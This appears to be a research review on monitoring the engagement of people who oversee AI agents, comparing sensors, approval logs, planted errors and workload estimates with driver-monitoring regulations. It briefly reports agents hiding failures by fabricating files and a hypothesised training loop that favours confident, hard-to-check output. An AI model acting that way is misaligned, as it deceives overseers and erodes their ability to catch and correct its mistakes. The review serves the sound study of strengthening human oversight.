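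In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a subtler mistake from their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing whether AI agents could do its ordinary work. In one test, researchers had filmed fruit flies while a small light turned on and off, and the agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with and without the light. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly's data to represent them all. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the results fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The researchers found the mistake only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

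An overseer who checked only the final figures would have approved them, however alert she was. Sensors would have shown her awake, attentive and looking at the output.

A researcher at the laboratory described another error of this kind. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so if an agent moves data between them without adjusting, every label can end up on the wrong video frame. The code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible.

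In driving studies, a brake light gives researchers a moment at which to look for a brain response, and a driver who is paying attention should show one. But if an overseer can't recognise an AI's error, the error may produce no response even when they are paying attention. The lack of a response therefore wouldn't show whether the overseer was distracted.

Unlike road hazards, AI errors might also change according to what overseers fail to notice. Mitchell and colleagues warn that companies often train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of the results. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could favour that kind of output, which would make mistakes harder to spot. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents hid their failures, for example by fabricating files. The training loop is a hypothesis that they don't measure,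 but if it exists, a monitor calibrated on this year's overseers and agents might work less well on next year's.

### Nowhere in particular to look

A car maker can write a simple rule that the driver should look at the road. There is no obvious equivalent for where an overseer should look on a screen. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five agents, in which researchers asked which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. To produce an answer, which should be two city names, the agents exchanged 90 messages, any of which could contain a mistake. The messages total 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

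Someone who knows the work well can sometimes create a place to look for errors. In another of the laboratory's tests, the agent had to work out when a fly's leg was on the ground. The researcher in charge plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, there is an error earlier in the analysis. An eye tracker could easily detect whether an overseer had looked at this graph, but the graph would still look right if every label were off by one frame.

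Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. Drivers usually meet the first and third without help, since they can see a truck in their lane and know what it means. Brain and body sensors are mostly relevant to the second condition, so they are most useful where the other two hold.

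It is often unclear whether an AI overseer knows enough to judge the system's work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, note that software errors tend to surface quickly because a computer can test the code, whereas checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner. Experts can also misjudge the limits of their knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced programmer who relies too much on an agent when working in an unfamiliar programming language. If that programmer approves faulty code, a break or a louder alert won't help, but a colleague who knows the language might.

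Gaube and colleagues add conditions for intervening, including authority and willingness. A driver can brake without anyone's permission, but an employee overseeing an AI agent may not have the right to stop it, or may have a productivity target that discourages stopping it. Brain and body measurements would not distinguish that employee from one who is free to act.

### Too much to do

Research on partially automated driving is mostly about people who have too little to do. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise AI agents often have too much to do. An agent can produce plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. The overseer has to remember what the agent is trying to do, what it has done so far and what its next step might break. Often she is also the agent's user and has her own work to finish. Under this load, people tend to take shortcuts, such as assuming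 that code is correct because it passed its automatic tests.

A monitor designed for bored drivers could miss an AI overseer's overload or make it worse. If it checked for drowsiness or low mental workload, it would find neither in an overloaded overseer. If it relied on prefrontal activity, which can also fall when a task becomes too hard, it might misclassify her overload as boredom and give her more to do.

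The two problems can also alternate. An agent might work alone for half an hour and then present several hundred changed lines of code. The overseer would be idle, then swamped, but her average workload over the hour would look comfortable. With several agents at once, she might never be idle. Gaube and colleagues suggest that real-time oversight may not be feasible when many agents interact, and that organisations may have to limit what the agents can do before the agents start work.

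When an overseer has too much to read, the useful response is to slow the agents down, group related changes together or bring in another reviewer. An organisation could often tell when this is needed without brain or body measurements, by comparing the number of words or changes waiting for review with the time available.

### Stopping the agent

The biggest advantage of AI oversight over driving is that an agent can often stop safely where it is. If it pauses for ten minutes while rewriting a report, the report is ten minutes late. Stopping a car on a motorway is dangerous, and even a minimal risk manoeuvre may leave it standing in traffic.

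An inaccurate monitor is more tolerable when a false alarm causes only a short pause. In the earlier calculation based on the takeover model by Du and colleagues, a car would have stopped at the roadside more than 230 times for each stop that was needed. The same number of ten-second pauses would delay an AI user by about 40 minutes. But a continuous monitor with that model's false alarm rate would raise about 100 false alarms an hour. Pausing for ten seconds each time would add nearly 17 minutes to an hour's work, so people would probably turn the monitor off.

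Passi and Singh make the more basic objection that a pause button is useless unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to press it. If the pause is automatic, the overseer doesn't have to decide when to press the button, but she still has to work out what the agent has done. Unlike a driver, she has time to do so.

Some agents can't pause without risk. The uses Anthropic found include trading cryptocurrency and responding to fires. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had carried on. For these tasks, the comparison with a moving car still works quite well.

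Engineers can also make more actions reversible. After the PocketOS incident, Railway added a delay to deletions made through the route the agent had used. This protects every customer, including those with an inattentive overseer or none. Anyone who proposes a brain sensor to prevent such accidents has to explain why it would work better than delaying deletions.

### Staging a failure

Researchers who study driver takeovers can stage failures to train a model. They can put an obstacle in front of a simulated car as often as they like and record what each driver does.

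AI oversight produces few such labels by itself. When an overseer approves a faulty output, often nobody finds out, and the approval looks the same as a carefully considered one. Even when someone does find out, it may be unclear whether she was inattentive, lacked the knowledge to recognize the fault, or never had the information she needed.

Organisations could stage failures by planting known errors in an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries, and suggest that an overseer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recommends similar tests that include some cases without errors, so that someone who rejects everything doesn't get a perfect score.

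Such tests need many cases. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would measure a reviewer's sensitivity, or d′, with a standard error of about 0.25. If a reviewer caught half of the errors and wrongly rejected 5% of the sound cases, the test could only narrow the share of errors she would catch at that false-alarm rate to between about 31% and 69%. If she reviewed 100 items a day and one of them was a planted error, collecting the 100 faulty cases would take 100 working days. Training a model on her brain signals would probably take many more days, because the model would have to learn to distinguish the moments when she misses errors from those when she catches them.

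Planted errors also test only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. The fly mistake would have been a good one to plant, but the researchers had to discover it first. An organisation would have to make sure that a missed planted error did no harm. Still, a missed planted error is direct evidence that an overseer failed to catch something, whereas sensor readings are indirect evidence. To be worth using, sensors would have to provide something that planted errors don't, such as a warning before the next miss.

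### What carries over

Despite these differences, the main mechanism is the same. The automation rarely fails, and the person's job is mostly watching. Passi and Singh apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, arguing that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones. The driver most like an AI overseer may be the Uber safety operator in Tempe, who had to notice problems without a takeover request from the car.

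Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people are supposed to authorise while a long plan is under way. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. They also cite an EEG study in which people who wrote essays with a language model's help had weaker connectivity between brain areas. This study is weaker evidence, because the writers may have had less to do, as drivers do when the car drives itself.

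Loss of skill is the most worrying similarity. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. After hospitals introduced AI to help find them, doctors working without it found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so differences in patients or effort could explain part of the fall. In simulator tests of 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total experience was.

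AI overseers may be more prone to skill loss than drivers. Someone with a conditionally automated car still drives by hand wherever the automation doesn't work. A programmer who hands all coding to an agent may get no practice, and a beginner may never learn to code.

Gan and Gan built a mathematical model to explain why organisations might let this happen. In the model, staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. As the checker improves, an extra hour of staff practice prevents fewer errors, so the organisation pays for less practice. The table shows simulated results for three checkers, including what happens when each fails after working for a long time. The time periods in the simulation have no fixed length.

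| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These numbers depend on assumptions about how fast skill fades and how burdensome practice is, so they don't predict what would happen in a real company. Over a long simulated history that includes checker failures, the organisation with the strongest checker still misses fewer errors than the one with the weakest (8.8% versus 15.0%), so the results don't show that the strongest checker is a bad choice. Letting skills fade can therefore be sensible on average but still leave nobody able to cope when the checker fails.

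Staff can partly make up for lost skill by being more suspicious. In the model, if they accept false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the organisation with the strongest checker catches 50.6% of errors when that checker first fails, up from 21.5%. Gan and Gan also point out that an organisation may be able to delay a decision or suspend the service until help arrives.

Promising to retrain people after a failure is not enough, because training takes time. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay above the required level until then, they would have to start with about 1.37 times the skill the job requires.

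If a reviewer loses skill over several months, sensor readings might suggest that they are working harder, because the same task demands more of a less skilled person. A monitoring system could misclassify this extra effort as better engagement. A test without the AI's help would reveal the loss much more clearly. In the United States, nuclear reactor operators take an operating test every year. To keep an active licence, they must also work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they can resume. Gan and Gan propose similar rules for people who check automated work, where the minimum amount of practice depends on how many errors they need to catch.

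## What reveals disengagement in people who oversee AI systems?

Researchers have begun to put sensors on people who use AI at work. Most of them wrote or programmed with an AI's help instead of overseeing it, and few of the experiments tested whether they caught its mistakes.

### Sensors on people who work with AI

Russell, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI*, had 20 people aged 18 to 25 use Microsoft Word, with and without its Copilot assistant, to answer reading comprehension questions, plan an event, write a poem and reflect on a favourite film or album. With Copilot, participants reported a lower workload on every task except the reflection, and they did better on the comprehension questions and event plans. But fNIRS sensors on the forehead showed no significant change in prefrontal activity, and a wristband showed none in heart rate, heart rate variability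 or skin conductance.

Only 14 people had usable brain recordings, so the researchers could have missed a moderate change. The equipment could detect some differences, though, because it picked up more activity during the reflection than during the comprehension questions. Russell and colleagues graded the finished work and did not record whether anyone caught a mistake by Copilot.

White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, asked 20 computer science students to read short programs, sometimes with Google's Gemini available to answer questions. A small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed every three to five seconds, and the students pressed a button each time. Driving researchers use this method to measure distraction, since people with less attention to spare respond more slowly. The students responded 11.2% more slowly when they had Gemini, although they rated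 their workload the same. They were still about 7% slower during the quiz that followed, when Gemini was no longer available. The quiz tested whether they understood the code, and most scored near the maximum with or without Gemini, so the experiment didn't measure how well they would catch errors. An overseer monitored this way at work would also have to answer about 900 buzzes an hour.

By contrast, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, took biometric measurements from students in Italy and Denmark as they programmed with and without AI. With AI, the ratio of theta to alpha activity in the EEG was lower during one task, and the students blinked more during the other. The researchers interpret both as signs that the students were less engaged because the AI was doing some of the work.

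These results may be compatible, since handing over the writing of code probably saves effort, while reading an AI's explanation next to the code adds some. But if a monitor treated any change in its readings as disengagement, it would partly be measuring how someone uses the AI. Burelli and colleagues also found that skin conductance was related to performance when students programmed alone but not when they used AI. If an employer calibrated a sensor on unaided work, its readings could therefore be meaningless when the worker uses AI.

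The best-known study in this area is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT. They recorded EEG from 54 people in three groups of 18, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, meaning the signals at different electrodes were the least closely related. Its members also felt the least ownership of their essays and were the worst at quoting from them. The researchers concluded that long use of a language model may reduce engagement and learning.

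Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, think this goes too far. By their calculation, the design called for about 159 people. The MIT team ran up to 1,000 statistical analyses on pairs of electrodes without clearly explaining how it chose them or corrected for running so many. The team also counted a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so people in a group with fewer significant connections didn't necessarily have less active brains. In the beta band, the ChatGPT group had more significant connections than the group with no tools.

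Even if the main finding holds up, it concerns authors. Nobody planted a false statement in ChatGPT's text to see who would notice it.

### Watching where reviewers look

Eye-tracking research has come closer to studying oversight, because it has included people checking code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software professionals reviewed four files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated, and each passage had the label for some reviewers but not for others.

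Reviewers looked at labelled passages for longer, by about 15 seconds (60%) on one complicated passage. Many said they had reviewed those passages more thoroughly. However, their eyes moved in jumps of the same length as before, which Khojah and colleagues take to mean that they were reading no more closely. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score who found them, so we can't tell whether the extra time helped.

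Some earlier experiments did look at whether people found errors in code. *GazeCopilot* (2025) cites one by Tang and colleagues, in which programmers who didn't know a language model was involved were more likely to overlook flaws in the logic. Khojah and colleagues cite another, in which people who looked at faulty code for longer found more bugs. A monitoring system can't use that link directly, because someone would first have to identify the faulty code.

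Eye tracking could still record which lines an overseer has never looked at. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a tool that estimates this with an ordinary webcam. Such a record would reveal only some misses, because people can look at a problem without recognising it. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* reports that radiologists overlook disease in this way too.

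AI assistance also changes normal gaze behavior. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, computer-aided detection changed how long radiologists took and how much of the lungs their gaze covered. A baseline recorded during work without AI would therefore be as doubtful for gaze as it is for skin conductance.

### The nearest thing to a prediction

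*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) came closest to predicting from brain activity that someone would miss an AI's mistake. Seventeen people in virtual-reality headsets watched a drone's view and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object on the ground was a target. An AI marked each object red for a target or blue for a non-target, and was sometimes wrong. In dim light, people did worse than guessing when the AI was wrong, making the right decision only 43.5% of the time.

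The researchers trained software for each person to predict whether that person's decision would be correct, using EEG from the 0.8 seconds after the AI's mark appeared. They then combined people into simulated teams of eight. When the AI was wrong, a majority vote of the human answers was right 42.6% of the time, while a vote based on EEG was right 68.3% of the time. Brain responses about a quarter of a second after the mark differed between targets and non-targets, even when people then pressed the wrong button. The researchers suggest that the visual parts of the brain had registered the object correctly before the AI's advice swayed the decision.

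The evidence for this idea is weak. The researchers seem to have scored the software on all of each person's trials, including those they had tuned it on. Their 11.7 million team decisions are recombinations of the same 17 people's answers. Across all dim-light trials, including those where the AI was right, pairs of people did slightly worse when their votes were based on EEG (81.2%) than when they voted themselves (84.5%). The researchers also did the whole analysis afterwards, so nobody received a warning.

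A follow-up, *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), compared a fast AI with a slower, more accurate one. The number, sex and ages of the participants match those in the earlier paper exactly, so they may be the same people. When the AI was wrong, people were right 50.2% of the time with the fast AI and 61.1% with the slow one, while the EEG software was right 70.1% and 75.8% of the time, respectively. With the slow AI, simulated teams of eight reached 100% accuracy without any EEG. Delaying an AI's advice until people have formed their own view might therefore help as much as recording their brain activity, though the two AIs also differed in accuracy.

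Nobody appears to have shown that a brain or body signal can warn that a particular person is about to approve faulty code, text or diagnoses from an AI. The drone experiments don't fill this gap, because people can recognise an object on the ground in a fraction of a second but may take ten minutes to find a wrong assumption in a 300-line program, or miss it entirely.

Related research looks for the brain's response to noticing an error, called an error-related potential. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of people working with robots, in which software detected this response with average accuracies from 54% to 87.2%. In most of the studies, the researchers deliberately made the robot misbehave, so they knew when to look for the response. Such a detector might help with an overseer who notices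 a mistake but hesitates to object, but it would not help with one who never notices the mistake.

### What approvals and interruptions reveal

An employer can learn a good deal about overseers' engagement without sensors, because software already logs how often they approve an agent's requests, how long they take, what they edit and when they interrupt.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns, compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving every step and start watching for trouble.

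That is plausible, so a drop in approvals is not by itself a sign of disengagement. But people who keep using an agent for hundreds of sessions may have been different from the start, and they may give it harder work, which needs more correction. An interruption shows that someone noticed one problem, but not how many others they missed.

Approval rates are even harder to interpret, because bad requests are rare. If 1 request in 1,000 is bad, a perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of requests, only 0.1 percentage points less than someone who approves everything. Even after 3,000 requests, there is a 5% chance that none was bad and the two would have identical records.

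Quick approval can also be the right decision. Suppose again that 1 request in 1,000 is faulty, and that a careful check takes 30 seconds and catches 80% of faults. Checking 1,000 requests would take 8.3 hours and catch 0.8 faults on average, or one fault every 10.4 hours. This is a waste of time if a fault takes ten minutes to undo, as it might when an agent edits a draft, but well worth doing if the agent could delete a live database. An overseer who approves the edit in one second and studies the deletion for a minute is behaving sensibly, but the average of the two review times would not show this.

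An approval alone therefore doesn't show whether trust is misplaced. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes a similar point about research on AI advice, where measuring how often people agree with an AI doesn't show whether they were right to agree. EEG can't easily show this either because, as *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* acknowledges, no brain response is specific to trust in automation.

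Too much suspicion of AI also leads to errors. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help. They failed to take correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, while the AI misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had been right to begin with. Rewarding these people for disagreeing more might have made them less accurate.

Review time looks more promising, because someone who approves 300 changed lines in four seconds can't have read them. But a log may not record the checking people do. Burelli and colleagues cite a study by Mozannar and colleagues in which programmers spent 22.4% of their time verifying an AI's suggestions, and up to 34.3% of the session double-checking and editing AI-written code. The share of suggestions that programmers accept, which is the usual measure, reflects almost none of this work.

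The pace may not be the overseer's choice either. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 experts 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Anyone who kept up would have looked careless in a log, even though the deadline forced that pace. Pace still matters, because doubling the rate at which radiologists read scans raises the risk of overlooking something by an estimated 25%, according to *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*.

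Long review times and frequent edits don't guarantee a good review. The reviewers who spent longer on AI-labelled code may have found no more faults, and an overseer can spend five minutes correcting a report's punctuation and miss that its conclusion is wrong.

### Planting errors

The planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues suggest avoid the ambiguity of an approval log. Airports already use them in threat image projection. Software inserts images of guns or bombs into X-rays of real bags, records whether the screener reports them, and then reveals that they were a test.

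The nearest equivalent for AI agents is the dangerous command that only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers blocked. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a more detailed example from medicine, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

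| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists had almost the same results. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to rate a scan correctly. An approval log would not have shown this difference. But the least experienced radiologists may have been paying just as much attention and known less.

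An overseer may also miss an error because it was hard to spot. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) accounted for this by including people who saw no AI suggestions. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, tutors who saw it answered wrongly 66% of the time, and online crowd workers 75.5%. People who saw no suggestions did significantly better on these questions, so difficulty alone can't explain the mistakes.

Such tests also need cases without errors, as Gan and Gan point out. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gave people AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Participants were generally less accurate on the ones with errors. The researchers also counted how often participants rejected error-free drafts.

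The hardest problem to solve is that real faults are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an agent's requests has a real fault, and the employer plants an error in 1 of every 100. Then about ten of every 11 faults the overseer meets are tests. The tests may keep her more alert, and feedback on performance did reduce the vigilance decrement in Mackworth's observers. But her score would then be a poor measure of how she performs on work without tests. If the employer plants only 1 error in 1,000, an overseer who handles 100 requests a day will meet one about every two working weeks. She could be disengaged for months before the employer could tell from her test results.

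Making these tests realistic is also difficult. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than anyone would tolerate in a real product. Invented errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. One solution is to reuse mistakes that an AI has made. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it had answered wrongly. Showing people the model's top two answers helped them considerably on the questions it had got right, but made no meaningful difference on those it had got wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

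Reusing old mistakes saves the cost of inventing them, but somebody still has to find enough of them and confirm that they are wrong.

Missing something obvious doesn't necessarily mean an overseer is disengaged. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists didn't report it. They were probably concentrating hard on finding nodules.

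### Estimating load from the work itself

If sensors are impractical and planted errors are slow, an employer might instead estimate how much an overseer can handle from their surroundings. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes this for submarines. In its example, a technician who tracks nearby vessels and plans the use of weapons also watches a security display for a network of nearly 1,000 devices. An AI investigates suspicious events on the network and explains its reasoning, which the technician is supposed to review.

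The submarine already records its depth, its manoeuvres and the number of vessels it is tracking. Conklin and colleagues use rules based on these records to classify load. Load is high if the submarine is tracking more than 15 vessels, if it has manoeuvred three or more times in the past hour, or if a torpedo is in the water. Load is low if it is tracking fewer than five vessels. When load is high, the software handles more of the minor alerts itself and shows the technician only the riskiest, perhaps with a single step of the AI's reasoning highlighted. The software can show more alerts again, depending on a separate estimate of how exposed the network is to intrusion.

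Using these records requires no electrodes or eye trackers, and no recalibration when the shift changes. But the approach is untested. Conklin and colleagues say that the thresholds need calibration, and they describe their central claim, that these records predict how well people review, as a hypothesis.

Even if the claim is true, the estimate describes the whole control room, so it would be the same whether the technician was attentive or half asleep. A more serious problem is that the rules treat a quiet watch as a time when the technician has plenty of capacity, while research since Mackworth suggests that people start to miss things during long quiet periods. As a partial safeguard, the proposal would require the technician to review some alerts at intervals even when the software could handle them.

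An even simpler way to estimate disengagement is to count the reviews someone has already done. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models what would happen if reviewers got worse at the task as that count rose. The model uses a list of 125 actions that a programming agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Turan labelled 42 of them safe and the other 83 dangerous enough to need approval or to be blocked. Simple rules and a language model score each action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a human reviewer.

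The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, follows a formula:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. By the 45th review, reliability has fallen to 1 − 0.02 × 20, or 60%. From the 65th onwards, it stays at 20%.

Turan counts letting through an action that should be blocked as 50 times worse than a false alarm, so sending nearly everything for review would be best if the reviewer never tired. The table shows the results for a reviewer who tires.

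| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, reviewing every action lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous ones, while reviewing 64% lets through about 35. Each safe action sent for review prevents no harm and pushes every later action further down the queue, where the reviewer is less reliable. But sending too few lets dangerous actions go ahead unseen, so safety is highest somewhere in between.

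If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the list, the formula predicts that full review would let through about 52% of them, instead of 57%. Splitting the list between two fresh reviewers would cut this to about 23%. Under the model's assumptions, adding a second reviewer therefore helps more than finding the best threshold.

The risk scores are real outputs from a language model, but the reviewer is simulated, and nobody measured how fast a person tires at this work. Turan acknowledges that the result that more review can be less safe follows from the formula. Three language models, playing reviewers with different attitudes to risk, also labelled the actions and agreed only moderately about which were dangerous (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

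Anthropic's test gives Turan's model some support, because testers blocked the dangerous command less often late in a session. But even early on they blocked it only about 17% of the time, whereas the reviewer in Turan's model starts at 100%. If real reviewers are that unreliable from the start, limiting how much they see won't help much.

### What each approach shows about readiness

Faas and colleagues use Sterz and colleagues' account of what makes an overseer effective. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control (not being exhausted or drunk, for example) and the intention to do the job properly. The table applies these four requirements to the four approaches.

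| Approach | Power to intervene | Knowledge | Self-control | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, body and gaze sensors | No | No | Partly, especially drowsiness | Little, apart from looking away |
| Approvals, review times and interruptions | Interruptions show that the person can stop the agent | Only if someone checks the decisions afterwards | Partly, if the person's habits change | Partly, since very short reviews suggest little effort |
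| Planted errors | Only if the person has to stop the agent to pass | Yes, for the kinds of error planted | Only in combination with the rest | Only in combination with the rest |
| Load estimates | No | No | An indirect guess | No |

Only planted errors test whether an overseer catches mistakes, but an employer can't use them to decide whether to hold back the next dangerous request. Sensors, review times and load estimates are available in time for that decision, but researchers haven't shown how well any of them predicts whether an overseer will miss a mistake.

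A larger version of Anthropic's test could show whether body measurements predict who will intervene. If researchers had recorded the gaze or heart rate of its 1,053 testers, they could have checked whether either measure, in the minute before the dangerous command, distinguished the about 143 people who blocked it from the 910 who didn't. They could also have checked whether it did so better than the number of prompts each person had already answered. Because each person saw only one planted command, nobody would have learned to expect it.

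## What do current rules require and forbid?

Carmakers have had to monitor drivers even though researchers haven't agreed on what readiness looks like. Many of the rules they follow come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) and specify what a car must detect and how many seconds it may wait before responding. The rules on overseeing AI are much vaguer, and other laws limit what an employer may measure.

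### Two checks on the driver

Regulation 157, which covers conditionally automated cars that keep their lane on motorways, has been in force since January 2021, according to United Nations treaty records. The car must check that the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car must issue a takeover request.

The car must also check that the driver is available. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs have each indicated availability in the past 30 seconds. The regulation's examples of signs are using a driver-only control, blinking, eye closure, and deliberate head or body movements. The table shows the slowest sequence the rule allows if a driver passes out.

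| Time since the last signs of availability | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 30 s | Warns the driver |
| 45 s | Issues a takeover request, with a visual signal plus sound or vibration |
| 49 s | Makes the request more insistent, including vibration |
| 55 s or later | Starts a minimal risk manoeuvre |

At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows, a car covers about 2 km in 55 seconds. The original version, which the United Nations adopted in 2020, had the same availability test but a limit of 60 km/h, at which a car covers about 0.9 km in that time. The car is still driving itself during those 55 seconds and must brake for obstacles, and manufacturers may set a shorter time.

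The car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, except after a severe failure, when it may start to stop immediately. If it can't continue past a known point, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the request early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds. If something unexpected happens, it only has to issue the request when it detects the problem, but it must respond to an imminent collision itself.

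During the manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and normally brakes no harder than 4 m/s². If it can drive itself faster than 60 km/h, it must also be able to change lanes to reach a safer place to stop. The driver can't switch the automation back on until the car has been restarted.

If the driver responds to the request by taking hold of the wheel, the car must also confirm that the driver is attentive before it hands over control. The driver counts as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road, looking at the mirrors, or turning their head towards the driving task.

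The man reading the novel would pass the first check because he blinks and turns pages. This is intentional, since the rules allow him to read. The second check would show that he had looked up, but not that he had understood what was in front of him.

### Hands and eyes

Few drivers now have a car that these rules cover. Mercedes and BMW, which both sold Level 3 cars in Germany, are abandoning the feature for now, according to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*. Mercedes is instead introducing a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h on motorways. *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026) reports that the system is due in Germany at the end of 2026 and that drivers must always be ready to take over. Their job will be closer to keeping watch, as Mackworth's observers did, than to reading a novel while the car drives.

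UNECE has a separate rule, Regulation 171, for cars that assist a driver who must keep watching the road. The original 2024 version requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. If the driver looks away for five seconds, the car must prompt them to look back at the road, and within another three seconds it must add sound or vibration. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must begin a safe stop within ten seconds of that stronger warning, which is at most 18 seconds after the driver looked away. If this happens more than once, the driver can't use the system again on that trip.

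A driver can satisfy the gaze test by looking back at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds, if the manufacturer considers that long enough for the situation. Manufacturers must also have a way of dealing with drivers who repeatedly glance away, but the regulation doesn't specify the method.

The EU also requires distraction warnings in cars that people drive themselves. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/* (2023) sets time limits that apply only to glances well below the windscreen, such as at a phone in the driver's lap. The requirement has applied to new types of vehicle since July 2024, according to a UK government summary. In March 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted a regulation based on the EU's, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules.

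Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, is stricter. Its ratings are voluntary, but carmakers want high scores. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) allots 25 of the 30 points for driver engagement to monitoring the driver.

| Rule | How long a driver can look away |
|---|---|
| Regulation 171 | 5 s |
| EU distraction warning, at 50 km/h or more | 3.5 s |
| EU distraction warning, from 20 to 50 km/h | 6 s |
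| Euro NCAP, one long glance | 3–4 s |
| Euro NCAP, repeated glances | 10 s in total within 30 s |

Euro NCAP also awards points for detecting phone use, drowsiness and impairment by alcohol or drugs. It counts closed eyes as a microsleep after one to two seconds and as sleep after three. A car can earn points by warning the driver or by making its own emergency systems react earlier, which helps even if the driver ignores the warning.

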